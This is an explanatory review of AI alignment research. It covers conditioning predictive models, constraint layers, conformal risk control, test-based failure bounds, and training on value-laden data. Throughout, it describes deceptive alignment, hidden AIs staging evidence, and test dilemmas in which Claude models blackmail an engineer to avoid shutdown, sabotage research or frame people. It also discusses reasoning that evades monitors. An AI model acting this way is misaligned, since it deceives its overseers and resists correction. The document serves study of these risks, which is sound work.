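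Commercial training often has both features. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models. This reduction is the best evidence that inoculation helps in practice. But the tests left out the training prompt, so they didn't measure how much misalignment that trigger would bring back.

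## Can a predictive model be made safe by choosing what it predicts?

Labels and inoculation prompts work by changing what a model learns. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed training a model purely to predict and relying on the choice of prompt for safety. The operator supplies observations that make a capable and trustworthy author likely, and the model predicts what that author would write.

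Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", the label of a research group in the field, it began a report presenting a supposed solution. A more detailed prompt could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. Even repeatedly predicting the work one researcher would do after a good night's sleep could be useful, because people get much more done on their best days than on their worst.

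### Why prediction looked safer than training an agent

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own goal and behaves well in training only so that developers will deploy it. They argue that this is less likely in a predictor because its intended goal is simple. A model that predicts text well must already represent much about the world, and the goal "output what probably comes next" adds little complexity. "Satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, so training may reach some simpler goal first, and a model with that goal could still score well by pretending to have the intended one.

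Two other arguments support the same conclusion. Training scores each prediction separately, so a model gains nothing by giving up accuracy now for a later advantage. Predicting web pages also gives a model little reason to work out that it is in training, which it would have to do before it could deceive anyone. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the paper, repeated these arguments about a year later in *the case for predictive models*, but acknowledged that they come nowhere near a guarantee.

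The argument from simplicity is weaker than it first appears, because a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as its data, which Hubinger and colleagues call its "camera". For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training text. A rule for which pages a company would have collected is not obviously simpler than a rule for which answers its raters would have approved.

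The proposal also depends on several assumptions. The model must still act as a predictor on prompts unlike its training text. It must have learned to predict the data collected by a specific physical process, such as scraping certain websites in certain years. If it instead accounts for every process that could have produced its data, it may assign some probability to someone simulating its world and changing the data at will. It must be able to predict the consequences of events that never happened, and the operator must know what it will infer from a prompt. Even if all these assumptions hold, choosing the prompt only makes it likely that the predicted text has a human author, and does not determine what that author writes.

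### The author is an unspecified variable

A prompt fixes some observations, but many different worlds could have produced them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a mixture over possible authors. The model has to guess the author from the prompt, just as it has to guess a missing label. The operator chooses the prompt, but the model's training determines how likely each author then is. Asking for better work changes those probabilities. Suppose 1% of authors are AIs, and an AI writes a document of the requested quality with probability 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for a human. By Bayes' rule,

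P(AI | document) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.91.

An operator who wanted an exceptional human researcher's work would therefore get a prediction of an AI's work 91% of the time. If one in twenty AIs is deceptive, the chance of a deceptive author rises from 0.05% to about 4.5%. The conditioning bound allows this chance to be as high as 45%, because only about one document in 900 meets the condition.

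Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. The players would almost certainly have been human in 1990, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a machine. They also saw a small sign of the problem when GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by saying an AI writer had written it, though they note that further training as an assistant might explain that line. The predictor needn't be superhuman to be dangerous, since nobody should trust even a person who is doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

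Adam Jermyn, who also co-wrote the paper, had described the same ambiguity in 2022 in *Conditioning Generative Models*. In his example, a prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, and she does well on a set of test problems. She could be a genuine expert, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a hostile AI pretending to cooperate. If the prompt also includes 132 theorems that Alice has proved, luck becomes an unlikely explanation, but a hostile AI could have proved them too.

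Jermyn responded by describing a world in which a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself, for instance because a desperate government has promised its weapons to any superhuman AI that helps it win a war. The operator could then check whether Alice accepts. This might expose an AI that would seize power openly, but Jermyn concedes it would miss one that slowly and subtly steered people towards its goals.

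### Ruling out AI authors

An obvious remedy is to add observations that make AI authors rare. Hubinger and colleagues suggest news of a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The operator could then read the research the model predicts, even though no one has actually carried it out.

However, each added observation makes the whole story less probable, which favours the explanation that a powerful AI already exists in secret and has staged all the evidence. Suppose the model gives this explanation a probability of one in a million and predicts that such an AI would produce exactly the observations in the prompt. Suppose also that the disaster has a probability of one in 1,000 and cuts the share of AI authors from 1% to 0.01%. The earlier figures for the document's quality then give the following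 probabilities.

| Author of the document | Without the disaster | With the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 91% | 1% |
| Human | 9% | 9% |
| Hidden AI that staged the evidence | 0.1% | 90% |

In this example the disaster replaces an ordinary AI with one that is trying to fool the reader, without making a human author any more likely. The figures are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a real hidden AI could not always know and stage exactly what the operator will ask for, which helps the operator. Even so, once a prompt is less probable than a hidden AI, adding more reassuring evidence can make matters worse.

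Training only on old text would lower that limit, because a hidden superintelligence was less plausible in the past. But it would also shrink the dataset and leave the model without recent knowledge. A developer could include recent text and ask about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But a model trained on data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so it may treat the prompt as fiction.

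Developers could also filter AI-written text out of the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict such text. If the filter misses some, the data no longer support that lesson. Even a perfect filter would let through text by people whom an AI had manipulated.

Another option is to accept that the predicted text may have an AI author and make a good one more likely, by describing a world where every laboratory builds AI by a safe method. The operator then has to know which methods are safe, which is much of what the research was meant to find out. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a useful backstop. They are more doubtful about accepting work from any author and checking it as a formal proof, because people can state few of the things they want from an AI precisely enough for a computer to check.

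Predicting only humans also causes a problem in ordinary use, because a model that predicts a helpful person will claim to be a person when a user asks. The operator could have it predict a person pretending to be an AI, or use a second model to rewrite the answers, but an odd request of this kind may make the model more likely to predict an AI author.

### Asking for less

The remaining remedy is to request only what people could plausibly produce. If a human has a 10% chance of writing a good enough document and an AI has a 30% chance, the probability that an AI wrote it is only 3%. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. Beyond that, a human author is so improbable that no prompt can make one likely, so they don't present the method as a solution for arbitrarily capable models.

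An operator should also avoid asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes the model more likely to predict what an AI author would write but doesn't improve the work. One suggestion is to try less and less probable prompts in turn and stop when the quality stops rising.

Everything so far assumes that the model can predict worlds very different from ours. Jermyn's first plan relied heavily on this assumption. It described a world that restricts advanced chips and bans machine learning research from the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years, and then publishes a textbook. Jermyn later examined how much of the idea would still work if a model could predict futures that fit its training data but not worlds with altered pasts.

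Such a model could still predict five years of alignment research. The operator could steer that research by supposing that people spend more time on the most important problems, or could ask what researchers five years from now wish they had done differently. Running several such predictions in parallel works well if the problem divides into separate parts, but not if each discovery depends on the one before. If the operator fed five years of predicted research back into the model as though it had all appeared today, that would be a very strange event, and a powerful AI would be the most likely explanation.

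Predicting further ahead requires conditioning the model on a world in which AI arrives later. Jermyn suggests starting with a mild change, such as a US ban on exporting chip designs, which might delay chip production by a few years. The operator would then add larger changes, such as a religion that values only human work. If the larger changes came first, powerful AI would still be likely when they happened, and the model could attribute them to an AI manipulating society.

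Running more predictions raises the risk that at least one will have a deceptive author, just as sending more replies raised the risk for the support assistant. The risk doesn't accumulate this way if a single fact, such as whether deceptive AIs are common at all, determines whether the author is deceptive in every run.

Some evidence suggested that the models of the time had trouble even with future dates. Hubinger and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers suggest training on documents in date order, or labelling each one with its date and web address. These labels resemble the control codes of Keskar and colleagues, but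 they are still only observations, which somebody could have forged.

### Predictions that affect their own outcome

Having a model predict what a human author would write doesn't remove every danger, because people act on predictions. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and make it fall. Several different predictions could each come true if published, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model gives. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a powerful predictor would favour outcomes that are easy to predict, which are not generally good for people.

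The operator could ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. But other predictors in that world might anticipate the model's output and influence events, so the authors conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI. This is stricter than requiring no hostile AI, and it pushes the operator back towards improbable prompts. Hudson has since worked on asking for a separate prediction for each way people might respond.

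### Do trained models still behave as predictors?

Companies rarely deploy a model that has only learned to predict. They usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, with a condition built into its weights. They cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that supports this when training includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. If p is the original distribution, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

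π(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1 and r(x) equal to the logarithm of the probability that x is helpful, this is exactly Bayes' rule. Two answers that were equally likely before, with a 90% and a 30% chance of being helpful, end up with odds of three to one.

Real training may fall well short of this ideal, and most rewards don't correspond to such a clear condition. Even when they do, the reward doesn't specify the author of the text the model predicts. Training for helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn the same reward. If training instead produces an agent with its own goal, changing the condition may not change that goal.

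A critic in the discussion of Hudson's defence called the safety proposal extremely dubious, arguing that it beats ordinary RLHF only if models generalise almost exactly as predictors and the operator understands which condition each prompt imposes. An operator who tries prompts and keeps the one with the best-looking results is optimising for appearance, much as RLHF does. Suppose 1% of candidate prompts lead to a deceptive author whose work looks better than anyone else's. An operator who tries 500 prompts has a 99% chance of including at least one of these, and will then choose one.

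The critic also argued that careful prompting gets less out of a model than other training does, so developers would have to wait for larger, riskier models to do the same work. A defender of the proposal accepted most of these criticisms for the models of the time, but expected larger models to arrive anyway and thought RLHF would become more dangerous as models grew. Hudson reported that most of the authors had moved on to other work.

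More recent evidence supports part of the predictor view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is already present before that later training. When used outside the chat format, finished models also tend to continue text much as pretrained ones do. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, and it continued the request as part of a computer file. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still describes the simulation of characters as a hypothesis.

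Other results count against treating finished models as pure predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water, and cut the message off just before the result. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model usually put both results near 50%. This might mean that the model has preferences of its own, or that it now predicts stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Either way, the later training changed how the model predicts text other than the Assistant's words. Marks and colleagues conclude that equating further training with conditioning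 is somewhat too strong.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports another result that is hard to explain as conditioning. After models were trained on stories about human characters, the Assistant showed those characters' habits, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, and a habit of mentioning crows is unlikely to identify any coherent character from pretraining.

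According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), finished models can also recognise when they are producing text themselves, which pretrained models cannot do. Hubinger and colleagues had warned about this ability because anything a model writes is a correct prediction of its own output, so the aim of predicting well no longer constrains what the model writes.

The problem of the unspecified author arises even if the predictor view isn't exactly right. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that its later training rewarded such a goal. The stories are a more likely source, so they recommend adding accounts of admirable AIs to the training data. They cite a 2026 experiment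 by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs during pretraining improved the finished assistant's behavior and adding descriptions of malign ones worsened it.

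## Which added constraints and tests widen the guarantee?

A well-chosen prompt or training set makes good behaviour more likely, but it puts no limit on bad behaviour. If an operator can write a limit as a formula, a final layer in the network can enforce it by correcting any output that breaks the limit. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on measurements, which support weaker guarantees.

### Rules built into the output

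Suppose the company lets a network decide how to compensate customers. Its first output is a refund in pounds and its second is a voucher. Company policy limits refunds to £2. If the network proposes (3, 4), a projection changes this to the nearest output that obeys the rule, (2, 4). It leaves (1, 4) unchanged. Activation capping uses much the same arithmetic, but this projection comes after the last layer, so no layer can undo it. The refund never exceeds £2, whatever the customer writes. The rule doesn't limit the voucher, though, so a network trained to please customers could make up for a small refund with a very large voucher.

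Developers more often add a term to the training loss that penalizes rule violations. This makes violations rarer on cases like those in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rules in any particular case.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, describe a layer that enforces any number of rules at once. Each rule says that a weighted sum of the outputs must not exceed some limit, and both the weights and the limit can depend on the input x. Together the rules are A(x)y ≤ b(x), where y is the output. One network proposes an output f and another supplies a vector w. For a chosen set of rules, the program computes

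f − A⁺(Af − b) + (I − A⁺A)w,

where I is the identity matrix and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix. Subtracting A⁺(Af − b) moves f to the boundary of the chosen rules, and the term with w slides it along that boundary. For the refund rule, A = (1, 0) and b = 2, so the subtraction gives (2, 4) and w can change only the voucher. Training can therefore choose the best voucher for a refund of £2.

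When there are several rules, the program tries applying different combinations of them. Suppose the company also limits total compensation to £4, and let w = 0. Starting from (3, 4), applying the refund rule alone gives (2, 4), which exceeds the limit on the total. Applying the total rule alone gives (1.5, 2.5), and applying both gives (2, 2). The last two results satisfy both rules, and the program picks (1.5, 2.5) because it is nearer to the original proposal.

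Zhao and colleagues prove that one of these candidates always satisfies every rule, provided that some output does. The guarantee therefore holds for every input, including those an attacker chooses. They also prove that, with the layer added, the network can still approximate any rule-abiding function it could approximate without it. The layer adds computing time, because m rules can produce up to 2^m − 1 sets to try, or about a million for 20 rules, although a reduced version of the method tries far fewer.

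In one experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with five outputs, five upper limits and three exact equations. On 1,000 new problems, an ordinary network trained with a penalty violated every equation, while Zhao and colleagues' method satisfied all the limits and equations. Their method took 1.3 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the ordinary network and 26 seconds for a conventional solver. The guarantee covers only these constraints, not the quality of the answers. Both versions of the method satisfied every constraint, but the one built on a simple network reached an average objective of −0.34, where lower is better, while the one built on a transformer reached only −0.16.

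### From safe commands to safe motion

A limit on each command doesn't stop a robot from hitting a wall, because safety depends on where the commands take it. A control barrier function turns a rule about the robot's position into a rule about its next command. Let h be a quantity that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The rule is that h must never fall faster than κh, where κ is a positive constant:

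dh/dt ≥ −κh.

The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, and at the edge of the safe set it must not fall at all. A robot that starts safe therefore stays safe, because h is always at least its starting value times e^(−κt). Engineers call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves.

Suppose a robot is h metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed u, so h falls at rate u. With κ = 0.5, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.5h. The robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away.

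*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) builds this rule into a trainable layer. At each moment, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that best meets the objective set by the network while obeying the barrier rules. Earlier controllers with barrier functions often kept much further from obstacles than necessary. BarrierNet lets the network adjust the equivalent of κ to its surroundings, and the guarantee holds as long as the value stays positive and doesn't change too abruptly.

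The layer needs an equation for how each command changes the robot's state, which Xiao and colleagues assume is known. Suppose the floor slopes, so that the robot moves 0.2 metres per second faster than commanded. The layer still enforces u ≤ 0.5h exactly, but a robot that starts 10 metres away at the highest permitted speed hits the wall after about 6.5 seconds. A sensor that overstates the distance by 30 centimetres also causes a collision. But a robot whose wheels turn 10% too fast would still stop in time, because that error shrinks to zero as the commanded speed does.

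If the operator knows that the drift never exceeds 0.2 metres per second, the rule u ≤ 0.5h − 0.2 restores the guarantee, but on a level floor the robot then stops 40 centimetres short of the wall. Larger uncertainty requires a larger margin, which is why Xiao and colleagues describe barrier functions as excessively conservative when the model is poor. The program must also update its commands often enough. If it updated them only every three seconds, a robot starting 10 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second would crash after two seconds, before the next update.

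Zhao and colleagues used barrier rules in their layer to steer a simulated wheeled robot around three obstacles. An ordinary network trained with penalties and an earlier projection layer each violated 2.6% of the rules, and both hit obstacles in the example they show. The new layer violated none, but it scored about twice as high on a measure that combines distance from the goal with control effort, where lower is better. When the researchers attached the projection to a network trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal.

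Barrier rules control the distance to each listed obstacle but don't protect against obstacles missing from the list. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't ensure that the constraints are complete or that the system model is accurate.

### When the rules conflict

All of this assumes that some command satisfies every rule. Suppose an obstacle ahead requires a car to drive at no more than 2 metres per second, and a lorry behind requires at least 3. An optimiser that must satisfy both rules has no solution to return.

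*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) applies the rules one after another, from lowest to highest priority. If the lorry has lower priority and the network proposes a speed of 1, the program first raises it to 3 and then lowers it to 2, so the car obeys the more important rule and breaks the other. Some rules, such as staying inside the left and right edges of a lane, have no natural ranking, so the designer specifies only the priorities that matter. The network computes commands for several orders consistent with those priorities and learns to choose or blend them.

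For unranked rules, the guarantee holds only if correcting for one rule never breaks another. Wong and colleagues designed their navigation and robot-arm tasks to meet this condition. Their camera-based driving task may not meet it, so they treat safety on that task as an experimental result.

Applying rules one at a time can also break a lower-priority rule unnecessarily. Suppose a £2 refund limit has low priority, and a higher-priority rule forbids a voucher larger than the refund. If the network proposes a £3 refund and a £4 voucher, the refund rule first cuts the refund to £2. The nearest output that satisfies the voucher rule is then a £3 refund and a £3 voucher, which breaks the refund limit again. A £2 refund and a £2 voucher would satisfy both rules, and CAffNet would have found that output. Wong and colleagues say lower-priority rules are broken only when necessary, but their formal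 definition permits this outcome. An operator can rely on the rule applied last, but on earlier rules only to the extent that later corrections don't break them.

### Limits set from data

Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is correct. But the company can often make its assistant more cautious, for instance by passing more messages to human staff, and use past cases to decide how much caution is enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed conformal risk control, a method that does this with a guarantee. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) explains and extends the method.

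The operator collects n calibration cases that played no part in training. A setting λ controls how cautious the system is. Each case has a loss, such as 1 if the assistant answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or passes the message on. The loss must never rise as λ increases, and it must never exceed some maximum B. If R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration cases, the operator picks the smallest λ for which

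[n × R(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. With 999 cases, B = 1 and α = 5%, the assistant may give at most 49 wrong answers. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5%.

The formula assigns the next case the worst possible loss. If the average over all n + 1 cases is still at most α, and the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, its expected loss is also at most α. The second condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the cases carries no information. It fails if customers' questions change, if someone tries to provoke mistakes, or if a contextual trigger appears only after calibration. When it holds, the method needs no model of how the loss depends on λ, unlike Wachi and colleagues' calibration of target returns.

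A small limit α requires a lot of data. With fewer than 19 cases, no setting can meet a limit of 5%, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases with no errors. The guarantee also covers only the average, so most of the errors could fall on a small group, such as customers who write in Welsh.

Overman and colleagues apply the method to properties of a whole model, such as whether its output always moves in one direction as some input grows. Suppose the company predicts waiting times, which should never fall as the queue gets longer. If the model predicts 12 minutes for five people and 10 minutes for seven, lowering the first prediction by 2 minutes would repair the pair. λ is the width of a band around each prediction, and a case has a loss of 1 if no value inside the band would repair it. With the same 999 cases, the operator chooses the narrowest band that repairs all but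 49. On average, the band will be too narrow for at most 5% of new pairs.

This controls the direction of the predictions in a limited sense, since it shows that a consistent prediction usually exists near the model's own but doesn't replace the model's prediction with it. It also doesn't constrain accuracy, so a useless model that predicted 10 minutes for every queue would still have the required property.

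Overman and colleagues also state a stronger theorem. If it held, then with α = 5%, some function inside the band would differ from a consistent one on at most 5% of inputs, with probability at least 95%. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it treats a limit on the average failure rate across calibration samples as though it held for nearly every sample. Suppose the band fails on 6% of new cases for four out of five calibration samples and on none for the fifth. Its average failure rate is 4.8%, but its failure rate is within 5% for only a fifth of the samples. By itself, the limit on the average guarantees only a failure rate below about 22%, with a probability of at least 78%.

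### What a clean test proves

Many operators have no cautious setting to adjust and can only test the network. If it fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In other words, if the true rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

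The trials must be independent draws from the situations in which the network will be used. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions may amount to little more than ten trials. The rule also counts only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Checking the same answers for more behaviours extends the guarantee to those behaviours but raises the limit. If none of 67 behaviours shows a failure, the limit is about 7.2/n for all of them at once, with 95% confidence. Forecasts of side effects can help an operator decide which behaviours to score, but the test gives no limit for behaviours that aren't scored.

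The test cases must also be new. If a developer adjusts a network until it passes a particular test, its score on that test is weaker evidence of how it will perform on other cases.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) showed how much a model's test score can differ from its general behaviour. Anthropic's tests place a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different data and measured the rate again.

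| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the reasoning, the researchers added instructions about values when generating the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The advice data looked quite different from the test. In that data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed what to do.

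The last two rows of the table look equally good on the dilemmas alone, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test hadn't reduced misalignment on such audits, and Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, among other things, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those dilemmas.

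The subject of the advice wasn't enough to produce the improvement. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. Another experiment used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

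Training on reasons gave developers better control over some behaviour in situations they hadn't rehearsed, which no output layer can do. But it doesn't bound that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios their tests don't cover, and don't expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found only that some training generalizes further than other training.

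OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, supports Lindsey's caution. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well and another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, then gave both the same training in mathematics and programming. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In realistic conversations the two models were mostly similar, and when they acted as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without the documents. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their result doesn't show how the documents and safety training would work together.

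Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended values came earlier in training. We would expect this if the fine-tuning examples fit several sets of values and the earlier description helps determine which set the model learns.

Training aimed at specific failures can also work beyond the tests used to develop it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents worked on several safety benchmarks at once. Their best methods reduced the problem on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.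 Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one. Anthropic cautions that the audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Audits of this kind depend on what a judge can see in a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activations. Such a monitor could allow tests to cover unwritten reasoning, but the 3/n rule would still apply only to failures the monitor detects.
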